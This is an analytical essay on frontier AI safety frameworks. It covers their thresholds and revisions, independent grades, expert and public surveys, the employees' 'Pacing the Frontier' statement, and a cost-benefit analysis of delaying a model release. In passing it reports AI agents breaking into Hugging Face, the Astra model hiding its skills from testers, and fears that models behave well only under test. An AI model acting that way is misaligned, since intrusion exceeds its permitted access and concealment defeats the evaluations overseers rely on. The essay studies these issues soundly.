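Whether OpenAI obeyed its own framework is debatable. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" when a model becomes Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. Arguably, the rule applied only from 1 September, and the safeguards existed by then. But OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and on 18 August it still described that update as future work.

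None of these steps produced a probability of severe harm. If the hypothetical company followed the same procedure, it might learn that six months of work had raised its model's refusal rate from 59% to 91.5%. It still would not know whether the chance of catastrophe had fallen from 3% to 2.5% or to 1.5%, and only the larger drop would justify the wait.

### Where the frameworks agree and differ

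Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April. The table also includes frameworks from Meta (February 2025), xAI (August 2025), and Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025), a state-backed Chinese developer that wrote its framework with the consultancy Concordia AI.

| Framework | Main risk areas | What follows at the highest level |
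|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Stronger safeguards and a published analysis of the risk |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; self-improvement | Development halts until adequate safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | An internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
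| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Development stops |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | The model must meet numerical pass marks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Development or deployment stops at a "red line" |

The six lists of risks are similar, and all include biological weapons, but the levels of ability that count as dangerous differ more. OpenAI's High threshold covers help with creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers help that would enable people with, say, an undergraduate science degree both to make or obtain such a weapon and to deploy it. A model that could guide a student through growing a pathogen but not spreading it might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

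The gap is wider for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic's can be met if the pace of progress doubles, AI is plausibly the main reason, and the acceleration looks likely to continue. Anthropic's threshold would therefore be reached earlier, but its framework would then mainly require better security, closer monitoring and a published report, while OpenAI's would require a halt once its own threshold was met.

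Anthropic requires itself to delay a model only in special circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing at other times too. OpenAI and Meta use something closer to a fixed threshold that triggers action when a model reaches it. Outsiders can check a threshold more easily, but it also gives a company a strong reason to decide that its model falls just short.

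xAI's approach is the most precise. Its model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Anybody can tell whether a model passes. The trouble is that nobody has shown how these figures relate to the chance of a catastrophe, and a model that lies in 49% of the test cases would meet the second one.

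The companies also differ on models they use only internally. Before large-scale internal use of a model it rates High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model misbehaving. Its framework doesn't require this for a model rated High only in biology. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed. The public might therefore learn of the danger after the company has begun using the model.

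Outside review remains limited. Anthropic must seek it only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public report. It can also arrange reviews voluntarily, as it did with METR in 2026. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Reviewers with this kind of access can contradict a company's account of its own safety, but management at both companies still makes the final decision on a release.

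### What companies loosened and tightened

The most disputed revision is Anthropic's. The company had publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it had to. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, removed that implied promise and turned several of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

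In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers pause and others do not, the least careful ones will set the pace.

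Williams and Freund accept much of this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. They point out that the old policy already had an escape clause for cases where competitors failed to take similar precautions, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also argue that the old rules gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

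In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) recorded on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished that threshold and kept only a higher one. The change shows why people distrust a limit that a company can move as it approaches it. It doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rule to avoid its consequences, since the company had promised additional reports on sabotage risk anyway.

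Williams and Freund worry mainly that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was real, and that a report that finds an unacceptable risk but defends going ahead will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. Finally, they argue that if competition keeps any company from being careful alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress that many safety advocates considered weak, which strengthens that last objection.

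In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that includes its reasons for believing the benefits justify the risks. The old policy would have required the hypothetical company to decide whether a 3% chance of 100,000 deaths was acceptable and to stop if it was not, whereas the new one would let it go ahead as long as it explained why.

Later changes made some requirements stricter and others looser. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review. In July it narrowed its promise to share the unredacted report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

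OpenAI narrowed its list of risks in April 2025. It removed persuasion, arguing that this did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. It made self-improvement a separate category and paid more attention to models that undermine their safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls the new structure more sensible but objects that the sections on safeguards rarely specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The Astra decision partly supports this objection, because OpenAI itself decided how much evidence was enough.

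A risk that a company drops from its voluntary framework can still be covered by law. Signatories to the European code are still expected to examine harmful manipulation, which overlaps with persuasion. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the European and Californian requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance, so each company's commitments are now spread across at least two policies.

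Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels below its critical ones. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier risk, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant. This makes the framework less dependent on a single threshold, because a model that narrowly misses the critical level still gets some extra scrutiny. The company also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or terrorist groups.

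### Independent grades

Two non-profit organisations published grades in July 2025. SaferAI, a French group, scored the frameworks on how well they identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American group that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asked a panel of experts to grade whole companies. The panel considered the frameworks as well as current harms, governance, openness and plans for controlling much more capable systems.

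| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework | FLI's grade for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C− |
| xAI | 18% | D |

SaferAI and FLI both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and neither thought any company was doing well. They disagreed most about Meta, which came third of the five on SaferAI's list and last on FLI's, slightly behind xAI. The difference may reflect what they were grading, since a company can write a fairly good framework and still do badly on openness or current harms. Their agreement is not entirely independent evidence, because both organisations take catastrophic risk very seriously. A grader who considered that risk remote might give high marks to a company that spent less on it.

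SaferAI later scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and they received between 8% and 35%. It calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best existing practice on each criterion. This is probably the most useful result for the hypothetical company, because some competitor has already found each improvement practical.

These grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, which shows why such policies are hard to grade. A grader who rewards firm promises would mark the company down for dropping its implied promise to pause, but Williams and Freund would give it some credit for admitting that it might not have kept that promise. More generally, Ziosi and colleagues argue that new safety practices for frontier AI often do not fit established risk management and may even undermine it. A high score for following the industry's best practice therefore would not show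 that the practice is good enough.

### Three releases of models that can hack

Three releases in 2026 show how differently companies can treat the same kind of danger. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, and in November it published the weights.

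No threshold in Anthropic's policy required the April restriction. The old policy had only listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment, and version 3.0 removed the listing. OpenAI did have a cyber threshold, found that Astra had crossed its highest level, and released the model two days later. A company's framework can therefore be a poor guide to how cautious the company will be in a particular case.

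Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start but kept the model from everyone else, including small companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software but were not selected. The value of that head start depends on how dangerous the model was. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

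In the hypothetical case, the model is worth $20 billion a year. Keeping it from the public for two months, roughly the interval between Anthropic's two releases, would cost at most $3.3 billion, and less if selected users still benefited. The restriction would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by more than about 0.33 percentage points.

With Fable 5, Anthropic recovered most of the public benefit and kept control of the model, so it could still improve the filters or close an account. But some people's legitimate requests went to the weaker model. OpenAI accepted a similar drawback with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company admitted its limits would also stop businesses and government agencies from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses. Such safeguards also have to keep working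 as attackers look for ways around them.

Moonshot put its main safeguard into the model itself. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model less useful to everyone.

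Unlike a filter, this kind of safeguard stays in the weights when somebody downloads them. But anybody with enough skill and computing power can train the missing knowledge back in. Moonshot gained the usual benefits of open weights, but if it later finds that 81% was too high, it can correct the mistake only in its next model.

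## What researchers, employees and the public consider responsible

Neither the law nor the hypothetical company's own framework specifies how much risk the company may take. It could look for a standard among AI researchers, the people who build AI, or the public, who would live with the result.

### A survey of experts in 2023

The best evidence of agreement among experts is a survey from spring 2023, a few months before the first frontier safety framework. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. Of the 51 who replied, an average of 85% agreed with each statement and fewer than 5%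 disagreed.

Support reached 98% for several practices, including assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit models, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Coordinated Pausing*, a later GovAI paper, notes that 93% thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

Some of these practices have since become law, so the agreement had some value, but it left the hardest questions open. Suppose three respondents all strongly agree that the hypothetical company should assess the risk before release. One has in mind two weeks of tests by the company's own staff, and another wants six months of tests by outsiders. The third wants a regulator to block the release if outside testers find more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. Similarly, people can all support a pause for "sufficiently"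 dangerous capabilities even if they disagree about what is sufficient. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, but they thought broad support was a good starting point for writing detailed rules.

Respondents gave less support to some practices that would constrain a release more directly. On a scale from −2 to 2, risk assessment before release averaged 1.9, compared with 0.9 for notifying a government before release and 0.6 for not releasing models far more capable than any existing one. Company staff supported notifying a government less than academics did (0.5 against 1.5), but they were more willing to let rival companies scrutinise their models. Neither difference was statistically significant, with only 25 respondents from companies and 13 from universities.

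The choice of respondents also made agreement more likely. Schuett and colleagues mostly chose people with a record of work on AGI safety and governance, and they admit that they probably favoured people they knew of. People who consider AGI a distraction are unlikely to have such a record. The sample also largely lacked specialists in aviation or nuclear safety, who have long experience of deciding when a dangerous system is safe enough.

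### What experts disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview programme, to find out why experts disagree. The researchers used language models to break each guest's argument about AI into five kinds of premise: present facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and value judgments. They then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and look for premises that could not both be true. They also separated basic disagreements from those that would disappear if a more basic one were settled.

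In the debate over whether AI threatens human existence, 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts and only 11% concerned values. In the debate over jobs, 48% concerned forecasts. Values made up about a third of the disagreements over AI companions, where people argued about whether a relationship with a machine can be real. There were too few of these arguments to be sure that values were unusually important there.

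One comparison is between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. LeCun argues that AI breakthroughs spread quickly, so nobody will keep a decisive advantage for long. He also argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. If somebody uses AI to manipulate people, for instance, the targets' own AI assistants will be at least as clever and will block the messages like a spam filter. He concludes that developers can manage the risks by improving AI gradually.

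Yampolskiy argues that permanent control of AI is impossible. He expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves. To guarantee their safety permanently, he says, somebody would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has ever done. People can recover from an ordinary security failure, but not from an existential one.

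Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace the men's dispute to whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one, and whether the history of countermeasures is a useful guide to irrecoverable disasters.

In the case of the hypothetical release, someone persuaded by LeCun and someone persuaded by Yampolskiy might both reject the six months of testing. The person persuaded by LeCun might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.6% and release the model now. The person persuaded by Yampolskiy might put it at 20% and never release the model, doubting that six months of testing would lower the risk much.

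These findings probably understate the role of values. Podcast guests often leave their values unspoken, and the language models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgments they recorded. Koçak and colleagues respond that their method recovers unspoken premises, and that an earlier project in which opposing experts talked for months also traced the dispute mainly to causes and forecasts. But hardly anyone favours extinction, so people have little room to disagree over values on that question. Two people who fear extinction equally could still disagree about whether to give up $10 billion of benefits to make a smaller disaster slightly less likely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio, another pair in the study, agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree partly about whether people harmed by a change that is good on average should still get urgent help.

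### Different meanings of safety

Experts who call a model unsafe may also be thinking of different harms. Some worry mainly about harm that AI already does, such as discrimination. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Researchers can measure such harms, and the victims need help now. Some advocates of responsible development therefore see the debate about extinction as a diversion from more immediate problems, such as the lost jobs and misinformation that Koçak and colleagues mention. These advocates might want the hypothetical company to spend its six months checking whether the model treats job applicants fairly.

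Other experts worry most about misuse. A model without goals of its own can still be dangerous, because it can give criminals and hostile governments skills they lack. This concern is a reason for filters, identity checks and keeping a model's weights private. The blogger Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 open letter on open-weight models. In its own response, the company warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said it had never advocated banning open-weight models.

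Experts who worry about loss of control point out that identity checks are useless if the model itself is the danger. They also doubt that tests can rule this out, since a model might behave well only during tests. Astra's ability to hide its skills from testers gives this doubt some support.

A precaution against one of these harms can make another harder to deal with. Publishing a model's weights, for instance, helps independent researchers check the model for bias but also helps criminals misuse it. Experts who understand a model equally well can therefore disagree about whether the same decision is responsible or reckless.

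### The employees' statement on pacing

People who work at AI companies have tried to find common ground despite these differences. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI progress if that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition would keep any company or country from slowing down alone.

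*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These figures are rough because they rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn. They are also a poor measure of disagreement, since some employees may not have heard of the statement and others may have been afraid to sign. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive signed, which probably made signing easier for the company's staff.

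The signatories' comments show how much they disagree about the next step. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe that progress is dangerously fast yet. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every future he can foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

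Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, criticised the statement for playing down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this seriously about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately. Thezvi shares many of his fears but defends the vague wording, arguing that a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

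Earlier statements involved the same trade-off. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety limited its warning about extinction to 22 words. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told reporters that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message, according to the NZ Herald. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. This statement gives developers a clearer instruction than the 2023 warning, but someone would still have to decide how many scientists must agree for there to be a consensus.

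### Resigning or staying

Jacob Coxon, a signatory of the pacing statement, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both of caring more about beating their rivels than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A week later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that several company leaders had called for slower development. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Coxon that he was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was still an Anthropic employee when he replied, so the two evidently agreed about the danger but disagreed about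 whether to work there.

The main argument for staying at an AI company is that it would fill the vacancy anyway, perhaps with somebody less careful. Safety researchers can also do some of their best work on the strongest models, which outsiders often can't use. An employee can object to a release before it happens and warn the authorities if nobody listens.

The main argument against working at an AI company is that capable employees help it move faster. Even safety research can do this, because customers will pay more for a model that reliably does what they ask. Employees with high salaries and valuable shares also have a strong motive to believe that their work does good. Leaving to do better elsewhere can backfire too. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started what they presented as a more responsible company in 2021, and according to Coxon, the two companies are now racing each other.

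Suppose a safety researcher at the hypothetical company would lower the chance of the catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points more than a replacement would. That would prevent $100 million of expected harm, a very good reason to stay. But if the researcher also helped the company and its rivals move faster, raising the chance by 0.02 points, staying would do $100 million more harm than good. Nobody can measure effects this small, so in practice people decide based on how much they trust their managers.

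Some people think it is wrong to help impose a serious danger on people who have not agreed to it, even if someone else would do the same work. Others consider it self-indulgent to refuse to take part if the outcome is worse for everyone.

### Professional codes of ethics

Professional codes offer employees some guidance. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, requires its members to avoid harm, treat the public good as their central concern and thoroughly evaluate the risks of their systems. The IEEE, a society of engineers, also puts the public's safety, health and welfare first. Under these codes, a manager's wish to release a model is not enough to excuse an employee who knows it is dangerous. If leaders do not act, whistleblowing may be necessary under the ACM code.

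The codes are much less helpful when people disagree about whether a model is dangerous enough to hold back. The ACM's 2018 code comes closest to addressing frontier AI. It states that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently as people use the system, or not deploy it. The hypothetical company could satisfy this rule by waiting six months, or by releasing the model today and reviewing its risks every week, although weekly reviews would be of little use if a catastrophe happened before the first one.

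Enforcement is weak as well. A doctor who commits serious misconduct can lose the licence to practise. The ACM can expel a member, but software developers don't need to be members to find work.

### What the public wants

The public expects less of AI than the people who build it do. In August 2026, Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their current work by then, while US workers expected 28%.

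In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that arguments about jobs depend mostly on forecasts. The staff would not necessarily be keener to release the hypothetical model, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may expect both larger benefits and larger dangers. Sacher and colleagues also studied forecasts, not opinions about regulation.

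In an earlier survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 48% listed curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. The most common fear was job loss, at 64%. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. More than 70% wanted the government to play a role in regulation, including 68% of Republicans. These answers are hard to reconcile with California's policy of letting each developer set its own limit on risk.

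*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an autumn 2026 poll by the research centre AP-NORC, in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

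The importance that respondents to the AP-NORC poll gave to human control is surprising, because people in the earlier Anthropic survey worried far more about criminals and surveillance than about AI acting on its own. 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese report on that survey, presents this as the main pattern in its list of fears. Opinion may have changed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Coxon resigned. But the questions also differed, and people can call human control important without worrying much about losing it.

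Public opinion matters because the public would bear much of the risk, and few people have had any say in it. But people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without having to give anything up. If all the benefits of the hypothetical model went to Americans, waiting six months would cost each of them about $30. Pollsters could ask whether they would pay that to lower the chance of 100,000 deaths from 3% to 2.5%. The answers would be more useful to the company than another poll showing that most people want AI development to slow down.

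## Choosing what to compare a release with

People who are asked whether they would wait six months to lower the chance of 100,000 deaths are choosing only between releasing the hypothetical model now and releasing it later. The company could also compare immediate release with never releasing the model, or with what happens if a rival releases a similar one. Whether immediate release seems better can depend on which comparison the company makes.

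The FRONTIER Act's test, for example, compares releasing a model with not releasing it. The hypothetical model could therefore pass even if six more months of testing would prevent $15 billion of expected harm at a cost of $10 billion. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent model tomorrow, the company's decision may make no difference to the public.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that developers can change the probability, so they should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. That is a good reason to compare a release with a more careful one, but it doesn't rule out withholding the model, which may still be too dangerous after testing.

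### Marginal risk

A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what would exist without it. If a model explains how to make a poison and a library book does the same, the model's explanation adds little risk. If the model also corrects a novice's mistakes, which no book can do, it may add a lot.

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in the debate over publishing models' weights. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues complained that studies of open-weight models often showed that a model could help with something harmful but didn't compare it with search engines or existing models. They wanted researchers to describe the existing danger and defences before estimating how much risk open weights would add. Later that year the US Department of Commerce also examined marginal risks, and recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them immediately.

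People can still disagree about the baseline. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than its predecessor, so attackers could do much more with its weights than with the older ones. The increase looks smaller if the model is compared with closed models that have similar skills. But a closed model's developer can refuse requests and close accounts, so an attacker who could use one only until somebody noticed did not really have the same help before the release.

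Many small additions can also produce a large risk. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, each adding 0.3 percentage points to the chance of the catastrophe. A rule that blocks only releases adding more than one point would treat each addition as zero and allow all ten, even though together they would add three points, or $30 billion of expected harm. If each company instead had to show that its model brought more than $3 billion of additional benefit, the ten together would bring more than $30 billion. The tenth model might well fail that test, because nine similar ones would already be on sale.

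Comparing expected values does not help when two companies each use the other's release to justify their own. Each can truthfully claim that its release adds nothing because the other will release anyway, but neither model would exist if both held back.

### If a rival might release an equivalent model

The hypothetical company does not know what its rival will do. Let *r* be the chance that the rival releases an equivalent model now, whatever the company decides. An equivalent model is equally useful and equally dangerous, and we assume that releasing a second one adds neither benefit nor danger.

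Waiting then matters to the public only if the rival holds back, which has a chance of 1 − *r*. As before, *p* and *q* are the chances of catastrophe if the company releases now and if it tests first. In billions of dollars, the expected harm prevented by waiting is (1 − *r*) × (*p* − *q*) × 1,000, and the expected benefit given up is (1 − *r*) × 10. They are equal when

(1 − *r*) × (*p* − *q*) × 1,000 = (1 − *r*) × 10, so *p* − *q* = 1%.

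Unless the rival is certain to release, its probability of releasing, *r*, cancels out, and the break-even probability stays at 1%. If *r* is 80% and testing would lower the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 1.5%, waiting prevents $3 billion of expected harm and costs the public $2 billion. Waiting is still worthwhile, but its net benefit is $1 billion instead of $5 billion.

A rival's release does not reduce what the company itself loses by waiting. If the new model would earn it $2 billion over the six months, the company gives up all of that either way. It may lose even more if the rival releases, because customers who switch may not come back. So when a rival is likely to release, waiting matters less to the public, but the company still has just as much reason not to wait.

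A company could easily misuse this argument by counting the rival only when it estimates harm. It would then report that waiting prevents $3 billion of expected harm but deprives the public of $10 billion in benefits, and the break-even probability would appear to be 5%. But if the rival releases, the public gets the rival's benefits as well as its dangers. Somebody who wanted the company to wait could make the opposite mistake and count the rival only when estimating benefits. They would then compare the full $15 billion of expected harm with only $2 billion of lost benefits, and get a break-even probability of 0.2%.

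The result also depends on the assumptions about the rival. In these figures, *r* is still 80%, and testing is assumed to halve the company's 3% risk.

| The rival's model | Expected harm prevented by waiting | Benefit given up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally useful and dangerous | $3 billion | $2 billion | Wait |
| Half as useful, equally dangerous | $3 billion | $6 billion | Release |
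| Equally useful, with a separate danger of its own | About $15 billion | $2 billion | Wait |
| Less careful, and withheld if the company releases first | −$13 billion | $2 billion | Release |

Whether a second dangerous model adds much risk depends on the harm people fear. A criminal looking for help needs only one model that will provide it, so a second may add little risk. But each company's model could escape its developer's control independently, so a rival's recklessness does not justify adding another model that might escape.

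The last row supports the familiar argument that a careful company should release before a careless one does. Suppose the rival's model has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, and the rival will abandon it if the company releases first. Releasing immediately then carries a 3% risk. If the company waits, there is an 80% chance that the rival releases, which carries a 5% risk, and a 20% chance that it doesn't, which leaves a 1.5% risk. The overall risk of waiting is 4.3%. On these numbers, the company should wait only if the chance of the rival's release is below about 43%.

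This argument holds only if the company's release stops the rival from releasing. If the rival would release anyway, the 5% danger remains. Releasing first could even make things worse, if the rival responds by cutting its own tests short. AI companies have usually responded to a competitor's strong model by releasing one of their own, so I would want good evidence before accepting that a release will hold a competitor back.

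The chance that a rival will release an equivalent model also grows the longer a company waits. Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, described Moonshot in July as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. A rival will probably not release an equivalent model within two weeks, but almost certainly will within a year. If a company waits six months and an equivalent arrives after three, the rival's model replaces only half of the benefit that the public would otherwise lose.

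### Why companies hesitate to wait alone

Two companies can both release early even though each would prefer that everyone tested for longer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. This table gives invented profits for companies A and B, in billions of dollars, after allowing for what an accident would cost them.

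| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A earns 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 1 by releasing and nothing by waiting. Releasing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both release and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by both waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the AI companies in 2026.

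Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: a larger gain if everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller reward for exploiting that company, a larger shared loss if nobody cooperates, and more trust between companies. Suppose customers avoided a company that skipped tests its competitor had done, so that releasing alone earned 2 in the table instead of 4. A would then do better by waiting if it thought B was at least 50% likely to wait, so the outcome would depend on whether the companies trusted each other to wait.

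Amodei's "Race to the Top" is an attempt to change the payoffs in this way. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea, but argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by staying ahead, Anthropic also pushes others to build superintelligence faster.

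The dilemma is less severe if being first is worth little. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later companies can learn from the leader's research and sometimes do better. Companies have also delayed models on their own. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports a longer delay at Meta. A company can evidently wait alone for weeks or months, at least if it can withstand the delay, but nobody has shown that one could do so for years.

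### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some frontier safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this only if OpenAI confirms that the rival has done so, publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer. It warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta builds the comparison into its thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

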